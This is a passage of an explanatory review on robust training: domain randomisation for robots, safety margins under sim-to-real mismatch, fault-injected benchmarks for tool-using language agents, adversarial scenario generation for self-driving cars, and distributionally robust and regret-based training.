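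Measuring the robot is another way to reduce the uncertainty. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator standing in for reality. The real pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, but the engineer's first guess was 1.0 for both. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better:

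| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| At the first guess | −771 |
| On all masses and lengths from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| At values estimated from 10 test runs | −344 |
| At values estimated from 50 test runs | −337 |

The widest randomisation range included the true values but hardly helped. Once any measurements were available, adding randomisation around the estimate worsened the score. Measurement suits the pendulum unusually well because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the target exactly. The standard kind of policy that Rizvi and Tomar trained has no memory, so it could not infer these numbers during a run. They note that very wide ranges might also need longer training.

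Rizvi and Tomar conclude that engineers should measure what they can and randomise what remains uncertain. The textbook chapter *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same advice for tasks that need precision. It adds that a policy trained on unrealistic combinations of parameters can learn the wrong behaviour.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

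*Offline domain randomisation* uses existing recordings of the real robot to choose the distribution of parameters before training starts. Each recorded transition consists of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s′*. DROPO, a method from 2023, looks for the normal distribution of parameters that makes the recordings most probable. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, write this as

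$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma} \; \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

where μ is the centre of the distribution, Σ its spread, and $P_\xi$ the probability of the next state in the simulator with parameters ξ. A simulator that makes the recorded movements likely raises the sum, so the distribution moves towards such simulators. In standard tests, DROPO transferred better than uniform ranges and two earlier methods that also used recordings.

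Fickinger and colleagues proved that the estimate is *consistent*. As the number of recorded transitions grows, the probability that μ and Σ differ noticeably from the true parameters and zero spread goes to zero. With unlimited data, the method therefore stops randomising and simply measures the robot. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with its parameters.
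- The search for μ and Σ covers a bounded region.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution.
- Only the true parameters, with no spread, reproduce the real robot's behaviour in the situations covered by the data.

The last assumption can easily fail. If a motor's force and a cart's mass are both unknown, doubling both leaves the acceleration unchanged, so recordings of the acceleration cannot determine either value. Recordings in which a robot never slips may contain little information about how slippery the floor is. Fickinger and colleagues also assume, as Chen and colleagues do, that some setting of the simulator matches reality exactly. They prove a stronger form of convergence under an additional condition on how fast the log-probabilities can change, but neither theorem establishes how many recordings are enough.

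### When reality is just outside the simulators

Even a very small mismatch between the simulator and the real world can make a policy break a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) considers robots that earn rewards but must keep their expected total cost, which might represent collisions, within a budget. A cost *t* steps in the future is weighted by $\gamma^t$.

In their counterexample, a robot chooses once between actions A and B, then stays forever in either a busy state, where every step brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or an idle state, where both are zero. In every simulator, A leads to the busy state with probability ½ + ε and B with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. With γ = 0.99, a robot that enters the busy state accumulates a total cost of 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 99. For ε = 0.01, the expected costs are as follows.

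| Action | Cost in the simulators | Cost in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| B | 49.50 | 50.49 |

The budget is 50.49. Domain randomisation selects A, which earns more and just meets the budget in every simulator, but in reality A exceeds it by 0.99 and only B is safe. The same happens for every ε above zero and up to a quarter, so simulators can be arbitrarily close to reality and still produce an unsafe policy. However, the excess is εγ/(1 − γ), so it shrinks as the simulators improve, and a small safety margin would have prevented it.

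As and colleagues calculated how large the margin has to be. The real cost *C* of a policy satisfies

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

*W* measures how far the simulator's prediction of the next state is from reality, averaged over the situations the policy meets in the simulators. *L* limits how sharply future costs differ between nearby states. In the example, the last term is 0.99. Adding it raises the cost of A to 51.48 and that of B to 50.49, so training would choose B.

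Nobody can calculate *W* without data from the real robot. SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, instead uses how much the predictions of different simulators vary. At each training step, several randomised simulators predict the next state, and SPiDR adds a multiple of the variance of their predictions to the cost. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ, such as the moments when a four-legged robot stumbles.

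As and colleagues prove that the policy stays within budget in the real world if this penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term. To show that it is large enough, they assume that reality is close to the average of the simulators and that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. If the simulators all share the same error, their predictions could agree and still be wrong.

SPiDR kept the average cost within budget on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 (ten trials). Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but went far over it on both robots. With SPiDR, both robots could still do their tasks. The car even scored better, because driving more slowly kept it from overshooting the target, and the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With an earlier robust method at its default settings, the Go1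 followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The budget applies to the expected cost, so a single run may still exceed it.

### Language agents with randomised faults

Tool-using language agents face a similar gap between training and use. They complete tasks by calling other programs, and most tests assume requests are clear and these programs work. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 199 tasks from existing tests and added 22 kinds of fault, based on reported failures in real software or on published studies. They tested 21 models. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, and decoy tools usually by 10 to 20. Runtime errors, such as a tool that times out on the first call, lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and misleading names or descriptions, such as a decoy whose name suggests it is fast or cheap,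 by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust, but the largest open model had 32 billion parameters and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples, each with one of 16 randomly chosen faults. They left out runtime errors to see whether robustness would carry over to them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

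| 3-billion-parameter model | No faults | All faults | Misleading tool information | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on tools | 60.8 | 39.0 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| After ordinary tool training | 63.8 | 40.4 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| After randomised tool training | 64.3 | 46.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Randomised training raised accuracy under faults without lowering it on clean tasks. It even raised accuracy on tasks with runtime errors, which were absent from training, by nine points over ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gain to persistence. The share of failures on these tasks in which the model did not call a tool again after the error was 47% after ordinary training and 34% after randomised training. But ordinary training had lowered the model's accuracy on these tasks, so about half of the nine-point gain only makes up for that loss.

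Training on the relevant fault helped more than training only on other faults. Accuracy on misleading tool information rose from 18.8% to 23.0% when the training examples contained only typing errors, rewordings and decoy tools, and to 30.3% when an equally large training set also included misleading information.

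## How are edge cases manufactured, and does training on them help?

Engineers who want training data to include a police officer waving a car through a red light have to create that scene, because a simulator that only varies friction and lighting at random will never produce it. Self-driving cars are the main example, because their worst failures involve events that even a large fleet rarely records.

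### Four ways to make a rare scene

The simplest way to make edge cases is to write rules. Experts list dangerous manoeuvres, and a program determines when a simulated car performs one. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) pick the car nearest to the learning driver. That car brakes suddenly if it is ahead in the same lane, cuts in if it is in a neighbouring lane, and strays into the learner's lane or makes a U-turn if it is coming the other way.

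With rules, realism depends on the experts' judgement, and somebody must check separately that the learner can avoid a crash. Suppose the learner drives at 20 metres per second and another car cuts in at 10. If the learner needs half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it closes 5 metres before braking and another 8.3 metres while slowing to the other car's speed. Braking can therefore prevent a crash if the gap is 15 metres but not if it is 10.

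Engineers can also edit a recorded drive, keeping the road and most of the traffic but changing one thing, such as the path of one car. The unchanged parts stay realistic. A real driver got through the original scene, but the edited version may have no safe way through. Large edits can also spoil the images. Waymo (2026) notes that methods that only reconstruct recorded scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original.

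Another approach is to search for behaviour that makes the learner crash. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, combined this with editing. Their method starts from nine-second recordings of real traffic, keeps the first second, and replaces one other car's path for the remaining eight:

1. A network trained on real traffic proposes 32 paths for the other car, each with a probability.
2. The program compares each path with the learner's last five drives through the same scene and notes where the two cars would collide.
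3. It selects the path with the highest score.
4. The learner drives the scene against that path, and training updates its policy.

The score of a path *Y* is

$$P(Y)\,\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j \; 0.99^{\,k_j}$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of the learner's *j*-th drive and $k_j$ is the time step of the collision. A drive without a collision adds nothing. Suppose the five drives are equally likely, and ignore the small discount for late collisions. A cut-in with a probability of 5% that hits the learner in four of the five drives scores 0.04. A wild swerve with a probability of 0.1% that hits it every time scores only 0.001, so the program selects the cut-in. The traffic network keeps the attack plausible in this way, but no step checks whether a good driver could have escaped.

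Finally, engineers can sample scenes from a *generative world model*, a network that produces what a car's sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's actions. Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's model generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Engineers can set the weather by describing it in words, place other road users, or send the car down a different route.

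The training videos make the scenes look plausible, and Waymo says that converting real dashcam footage gives the most realistic results. But a scene can look plausible and still break the laws of physics or leave the car no safe way out. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) describe how errors build up in long simulations, making scenes drift or contain things that should not be there. They also warn that better-looking output does not necessarily lead to safer driving.

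### Results of adversarial training for driving

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of training driving policies on 400 recorded scenes, then tested the policies on 100 others. The first used the recordings unchanged, and the second added rule-based attacks. The third used attacks computed once, before training, against the recorded car's path. The fourth, CAT, kept generating new attacks against the policy's current behaviour. The table gives results in per cent. Route completion is the share of the route that the car covered.

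| Training | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 72.9 | 19.9 | 43.3 |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4 | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| Fixed attacks | 68.9 | 17.2 | 37.0 |
| CAT | 72.5 | 13.4 | 28.2 |

The column for crashes in recorded traffic is the best evidence, because those scenes are new to the learner and CAT did not generate them. CAT reduced crashes there by about a third, with almost no loss of progress. But this was all in a simulator, and a policy that crashes in 13% of nine-second scenes is far too unsafe for real roads, even though the scenes were unusually difficult.

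CAT's attacker aims only at collisions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, whose attacker tries to lower the learner's total reward, so it also finds scenes in which the learner stalls or leaves the road. The ideal attacker would choose a path *Y* with probability

$$P^*(Y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\; e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where *J* is the reward the learner would get. The temperature τ sets how strongly the attacker prefers harmful paths to common ones. ADV-0 also retrains the network that proposes the paths, so that the attacks keep up as the learner improves.

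The ADV-0 paper tested each kind of training against attacks from other methods. These crash rates are percentages averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms. SAGE is an attack generator that none of these policies had trained against.

| Training | Recorded traffic | Rule-based attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 33.9 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 31.2 |
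| CAT | 18.3 | 26.1 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 21.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 |

Every kind of adversarial training helped against every kind of attack, including SAGE. But CAT lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in its creators' test, which used a single learning algorithm. ADV-0's advantage may also shrink in independent tests.

A further test used rare scenes from real recordings, such as those with less than 0.4 seconds to a collision. With simulated traffic that reacted to the learner, near misses occurred in 90% of scenes after training on recordings only, 83% after CAT and 63% after ADV-0. The average shortest time to a collision also rose, from 0.59 seconds with recordings only to 0.99 seconds with ADV-0. This suggests that the improvement is real and that the near-miss rate, which excludes actual collisions, did not fall because of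 more crashes.

The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower bound on real-world performance:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the highest achievable value, γ is the discount on future rewards, and KL is the average divergence between the attacker's traffic and normal traffic. With γ = 0.99, the root is multiplied by 140 $V_{\max}$. The bound is then above zero only if the divergence is less than about 0.00005, which means the attacker can barely change the traffic. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for ADV-0 than the theorem is.

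VILTA uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that handles images and text, to design attacks. A rule selects the manoeuvre, and Gemini edits the car's predicted path to carry it out. A program then smooths the path and passes it to a controller that keeps it physically possible. Chen and colleagues trained the policy in one simulated town and tested it there and in two others. They compared it with CAT and with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards but adds no attacks. The table gives crash rates in per cent.

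| Town | Traffic | VLM-RL | CAT | VILTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | VILTA attacks | 57 | 73 | 50 |
| Training town | Normal | 23 | 30 | 27 |
| New town 1 | VILTA attacks | 37 | 50 | 13 |
| New town 1 | Normal | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| New town 2 | VILTA attacks | 50 | 47 | 40 |
| New town 2 | Normal | 33 | 23 | 23 |

VILTA had the lowest crash rate under attack in all three towns, but its own generator produced the attacks. In normal traffic, its crash rate was seven points lower than that of the better of the other two methods in one new town and the same in the other, while VLM-RL did better in the training town. The rates and their spread are consistent with ten drives for each of three training runs. If that is how it was tested, each percentage comes from about 30 drives, and a seven-point difference is about two crashes. VILTA has no results from real roads or recorded traffic.

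### Importance weights

Engineers cannot use crash rates under attack to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), put the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. Showing that a car is equally safe can take hundreds of millions of miles of normal driving. They therefore concentrate simulation on dangerous moments, then correct the estimated crash rate to account for this.

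The correction is called *importance sampling*. If a sequence of events *x* has probability *P(x)* in normal traffic and *q(x)* in the test, each crash counts with a weight of *P(x)/q(x)*:

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one drive in 100,000, but the simulator produces it on one in 100, which is 1,000 times too often. In 10,000 simulated drives there are about 100 cut-ins. If the car crashes in 20 of them, the raw crash rate is 0.2%. Weighting each crash by 1/1,000 corrects for the extra cut-ins and gives a rate of two in a million. This matches the real rate, because one drive in 100,000 has a cut-in and a fifth of cut-ins end in a crash.

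Feng and colleagues trained simulated cars to decide when to attack the car being tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of making that car crash as often as possible, because nearly all the data came from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. Removing those moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, allowed the attackers to learn.

In simulated 400-metre drives, the tested car crashed about 3 times in 1,000 with these attackers and 1.6 times in 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test. The new method needed about 91,000 drives to reach the same precision as 190 million drives in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car around a test track among virtual vehicles, and needed about 156 tests instead of an estimated 25 million.

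The weights cannot correct for hazards that the simulator never produces. Feng and colleagues, for example, varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out weather. The estimate also depends on an accurate model of normal traffic.

### How too many hazards can distort a policy

Feng and colleagues used the weights for testing and left training to later work. The same issue arises in training, because a policy learns how common hazards are from the scenes it sees. Suppose a car drifting towards the line from the next lane cuts in once in 1,000 times in real traffic, but half the time in the training scenes. If the penalty is 1 point for braking and 100 for failing to brake when a car cuts in, the average penalty for driving on is 0.1 points in real traffic and 50 in training. The policy therefore learns to brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts, which annoys passengers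 and endangers the car behind.

Weighting the cut-in scenes by 1/500, and the others by about 2, brings the average penalty for driving on back to 0.1. But full correction also makes a rare crash count for very little in training again, though the policy has trained on more examples of it. Training needs no correction if the policy can tell a cut-in from harmless drifting in time. If it can detect a reliable warning sign, such as a turn signal, it can brake for that and ignore harmless drifting, however many cut-ins the training scenes contain.

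In CAT's experiments, policies trained on rule-based attacks crashed less often in recorded traffic than those trained on recordings alone, but covered ten percentage points less of the route. Zhang and colleagues call these policies over-conservative. VILTA's results suggest that fewer attacks can work better. With one attack scene for every two normal ones, the policy crashed in 50% of drives under attack and 27% of normal drives in the training town. With one for every eight, the figures were 30% and 23%, though they come from very few drives.

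The strength of the attacks matters too. ADV-0 worked best at a moderate temperature of 0.1. At temperatures near zero, the attacker always picked the most damaging path and probably overwhelmed the learner early in training. At 5, its choices were so close to random that the method resembled domain randomisation.

### What companies report about world models

Developers argue that real driving alone cannot supply the events they need. Wayve, a British self-driving company, gives an example in Automotive World. The United States has about one crash per 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of crashes involve a tree, which works out to about one tree collision per 840 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, so even if they drove like average people, they would probably not have hit a tree.

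Waymo says that its driving system has covered billions of miles in simulation. Its examples of generated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates video from several cameras at once, showing common and rare situations in Britain, the United States and Germany. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. Wayve offers GAIA-3 for testing "what-if" versions of dangerous scenes.

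These descriptions show what the models can generate, but not how much they improve driving. Waymo's announcement doesn't include a measure of how closely the generated scenes match real ones, or crash rates for its driving system with and without them. It is also unclear how much Waymo uses the scenes for training as well as testing. Three months after Waymo showed the flooded street, it recalled cars that could drive into standing water. The recall doesn't prove that the world model failed, but it shows that cars may still mishandle a hazard that the model can generate.

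### Hard cases for text and images

Language researchers often ask people to write hard cases. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave writers a passage and asked for statements about it that a model would misjudge. The model had to decide whether each statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. Other people checked the answers. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for a total of three rounds. Dynabench, an online platform from 2021, extended this method to other tasks.

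Evidence is mixed on whether training on such examples helps on other data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found that question-answering models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources. More rounds may help. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages, and the resulting model made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than a model trained on ordinary examples.

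A *counterfactual edit* changes an example just enough to change its correct label, for instance by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found that classifiers trained on original reviews did badly on edited ones and vice versa, while classifiers trained on both kinds did well on both. But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that, for the task in *Adversarial NLI*, models trained with added edited examples generalised no better than models trained with the same number of ordinary ones.

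A comparable edit to an image keeps the background and replaces the object, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The diffusion-generated images that improved robustness on CIFAR-10, by contrast, show ordinary cats and trucks, not rare cases.

### How synthetic cases go wrong

People who try to fool a model may write statements too ambiguous to have a clear correct answer, so *Adversarial NLI* had other people check them. In driving, ADV-0 uses a quick geometric estimate to judge which of two attacks is worse for the learner. The estimate agreed with full simulation on 80% of pairs. Its errors did limited harm, since the attacks it selected reduced the learner's reward to 29.9, compared with 27.6 for attacks selected by full simulation.

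A scene can also be impossible to drive through safely. If the learner crashes whatever it does, it cannot learn from the scene which action is better, and may learn only to avoid driving near other cars. VILTA's smoothing step rules out paths that no car could follow, but an attacker can still make a crash unavoidable using physically possible paths.

A model can also learn to recognise the generator instead of the danger, as the deepfake detectors that overfitted to traces of particular attacks may have done. Both CAT and VILTA use one attacking car per scene. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that most accidents involve only two road users. Still, a policy trained this way could learn to ignore the other cars once one has attacked.

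Many synthetic scenes may be near copies of one another, so even a large set can add little variety. Fixed attacks helped less than CAT's changing ones, perhaps because the learner had memorised the fixed ones. When training the attacker, ADV-0 discards comparisons between paths that are too similar.

No one has a complete list of hazards against which to measure coverage. If a car completes *n* generated scenes without a crash, the 3/*n* rule limits its estimated failure rate only for scenes from that generator. Even a familiar hazard can involve several different problems. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Some cars might not recognise the closure, while others might wrongly prioritise avoiding another risk. An expert's list could cover both problems with one entry, "closed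 lane", but a scene that trains a car to recognise the signs may not correct its priorities.

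## Should training favour the average case, the worst case or the greatest regret?

Whether training environments come from recordings, random draws or a search, engineers have to decide how much each one should count. Suppose a robot will work in a common, an uncommon or a rare environment, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and training can produce any of three policies:

| Policy | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Average score | Worst score | Maximum regret |
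|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 20 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 40 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 12 | 48.1 | 12 | 50 |
| R | 80 | 60 | 5 | 73.25 | 5 | 20 |

A policy's *regret* in an environment is the best achievable score there minus the policy's own score. If no other policy does better, the best achievable scores are 100, 60 and 12, so P's regrets are 0, 40 and 12. P has the highest average score, Q has the highest worst-case score and R has the smallest maximum regret.

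Choosing by the average gives rare environments very little influence. P would still win even if it scored −190 in the rare one. Choosing by the worst score considers only each policy's worst environment, so Q wins although it gives up 50 points in the common environment to gain 12 in one that occurs 5% of the time. If every policy scored zero in a fourth environment, all three would tie under this rule.

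Leonard Savage proposed minimising the maximum regret in 1951. Under this criterion, impossible environments don't affect the choice of policy, because regret there is zero. But the criterion ignores probabilities and requires engineers to know the best achievable score in each environment. Adding a policy can also change the ranking of the others. If a specialist policy could score 100 in the rare environment and zero elsewhere, the maximum regrets of P, Q and R would become 100, 88 and 95, and Q would be the best choice.

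### Distributions close to the training data

For a classifier, the environments are distributions of data. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a whole set $\mathcal{D}$ of distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{D\in\mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) lets $\mathcal{D}$ contain every distribution within a *Wasserstein distance* ρ of $P_0$, the distribution the training data came from. This distance is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's experiments, each change to an input is measured by its squared length, and labels can't change. With ρ = 1, an adversary can move every input by a length of 1, or move one input in a hundred by 10 and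 leave the rest alone. Ordinary adversarial training instead sets the same limit on how far each input can move.

To make training practical, Sinha and colleagues replaced the limit with a price γ for each unit of cost. For each example, a gradient search looks for the altered input that achieves

$$\phi_\gamma(x, y) = \max_{x'} \big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),\, y) - \gamma\,|x'-x|^2\big]$$

and training then updates the model on that input. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards. The expression then has only one peak, and the search is sure to find it. PGD offers no such assurance. The method needs a network with smooth functions in place of ReLUs.

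The result is a certificate. With high probability over the draw of the *n* training examples,

$$\max_{D:\,W(D,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_D[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon_n$$

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance and $\varepsilon_n$ is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The certificate bounds the average loss on every distribution close enough to $P_0$, including distributions with inputs that never occurred in training. It does not bound the loss on individual inputs, since an average loss of 0.1 could mean a loss of 10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. The distributions also have to be very close to $P_0$. A lower penalty on changing the inputs allows larger changes, but then the search may miss the maximum and the computed bound may be too low. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that $\varepsilon_n$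 may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted their certificates. On handwritten digits, their method matched or beat ordinary adversarial training against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

A larger set $\mathcal{D}$ covers more kinds of shift, but the model may then prepare for implausible distributions at the expense of likely ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore limited the set to mixtures of known groups, such as waterbirds photographed over land. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the method, *group DRO*, minimises that group's loss:

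1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where ℓ is the loss on the example and η a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 1, one example from each group changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69.

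The table compares group DRO with ordinary training and with fixed weights that make all groups count equally. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, CelebA contains faces that the model sorts by hair colour, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. The last three columns give accuracy on the worst group in per cent.

| Data set | Smallest group in training | Ordinary | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
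|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 (agreement despite a word like "never") | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

These gains depended on strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings, the networks classified almost every training example correctly in every group. The training losses were all close to zero, so there was no worst group to favour, and on CelebA the worst group's test accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the usual penalty on large parameters a thousandfold. The network could no longer fit all the training data, so fitting one group better meant fitting another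 worse. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, which favoured the larger groups over the small one.

Minimising an average of group losses with fixed weights cannot always replace minimising the worst-group loss. Suppose training can produce three models. The first has a loss of 0 on group A and 1 on group B, the second has the reverse, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But with any fixed weights *w* and 1 − *w*, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example, and prove that suitable weights always exist if the loss is convex, which it is not for deep networks.

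Simple rebalancing often does about as well as group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave each method the same number of tuning attempts on four data sets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5% with group DRO and 78.8% when they discarded examples until all groups were the same size. Discarding examples was also about seven times faster. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI; on the other three data sets it averaged 81.3%, against 82.2% for discarding examples.

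Group labels mattered most for choosing among finished models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost about 15 points. Tuning may also explain some of the original gains, since ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA's worst group in their tests, compared with 47.8% in the earlier tests.

Later studies also found that balance matters a great deal. Last-layer retraining, which needs little extra compute, trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on data held back from the first stage. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that this helps the worst group mainly when the held-back data are better balanced than the training set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports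 that weighting individual examples gave better results than group DRO with fewer group labels. However, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models more than last-layer retraining did, though it took longer.

All these methods depend on the choice of groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that both group DRO and resampling reduced worst-group accuracy when the data was divided in certain ways.

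### The worst simulators

Engineers can train robots for bad cases in a similar way. EPOpt, a method from 2016, runs the policy in many randomly drawn simulators and updates it only on the lowest-scoring episodes, for instance the worst tenth. The smaller this fraction, the more training favours the worst case over the average. For the three policies at the start, the average over the worst 20% of cases is 15 for P, 40.5 for Q and 46.25 for R, so R is best. P is best when the fraction is 100%, and Q is best when it is 5%.

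RARL (2017) trains a second agent to push the robot in whatever way most reduces its reward, while the robot learns to withstand the pushes. Engineers have to limit the force, just as they have to exclude driving scenes in which a crash is unavoidable. Impossible tasks become a bigger problem if the opponent can design the whole environment. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) note in *No Regrets* that opponents which minimise the agent's reward often produce unsolvable environments.

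### Environments chosen for regret

Dennis and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2020 with PAIRED. One network generates *levels*, such as mazes, and two agents attempt each of them. The generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's, which serves as an estimate of the first agent's regret. An impossible maze earns the generator nothing because both agents fail. It has to find mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, and the first agent then trains on them. In symbols, with *U* for the expected score and $\pi^*_\theta$ for the best policy in level θ, the game is

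$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big[U(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - U(\pi, \theta)\big]$$

The guarantee applies at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose solving a level scores 1 and failing scores 0, and some policy solves every solvable level. That policy has zero regret everywhere, whereas any policy that always fails a solvable level has a regret of 1 there. A policy that minimises the maximum regret must therefore solve every solvable level that the generator can produce, however rare.

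Nothing ensures that training reaches this equilibrium. The generator places many objects before it receives a single reward, so it is hard to learn which objects mattered. Its levels also tend to become too similar. Most later methods therefore start from random levels. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to them.

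These methods still need an estimate of the best achievable score. One common estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved on the level, and another measures how often the agent does better than it expected. Rutherford and colleagues checked both on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task and found that both estimates tended to rise with the agent's success rate. On solvable levels, true regret should fall as success rises, so the methods spent much of their training on levels the agent had already mastered.

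Rutherford and colleagues instead chose levels by *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. They ran the agent on thousands of random levels, kept the most learnable, and trained it on a mix of these and new random levels. To evaluate the method, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found those on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on them again. Agents trained this way did better on their worst levels than agents trained with domain randomisation or PLR, in robot navigation and two kinds of maze.

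A version that used exact regret did about as well in single-robot navigation, which suggests that the problem was with the estimates rather than the theory. But that version had an advantage because it drew only solvable levels.

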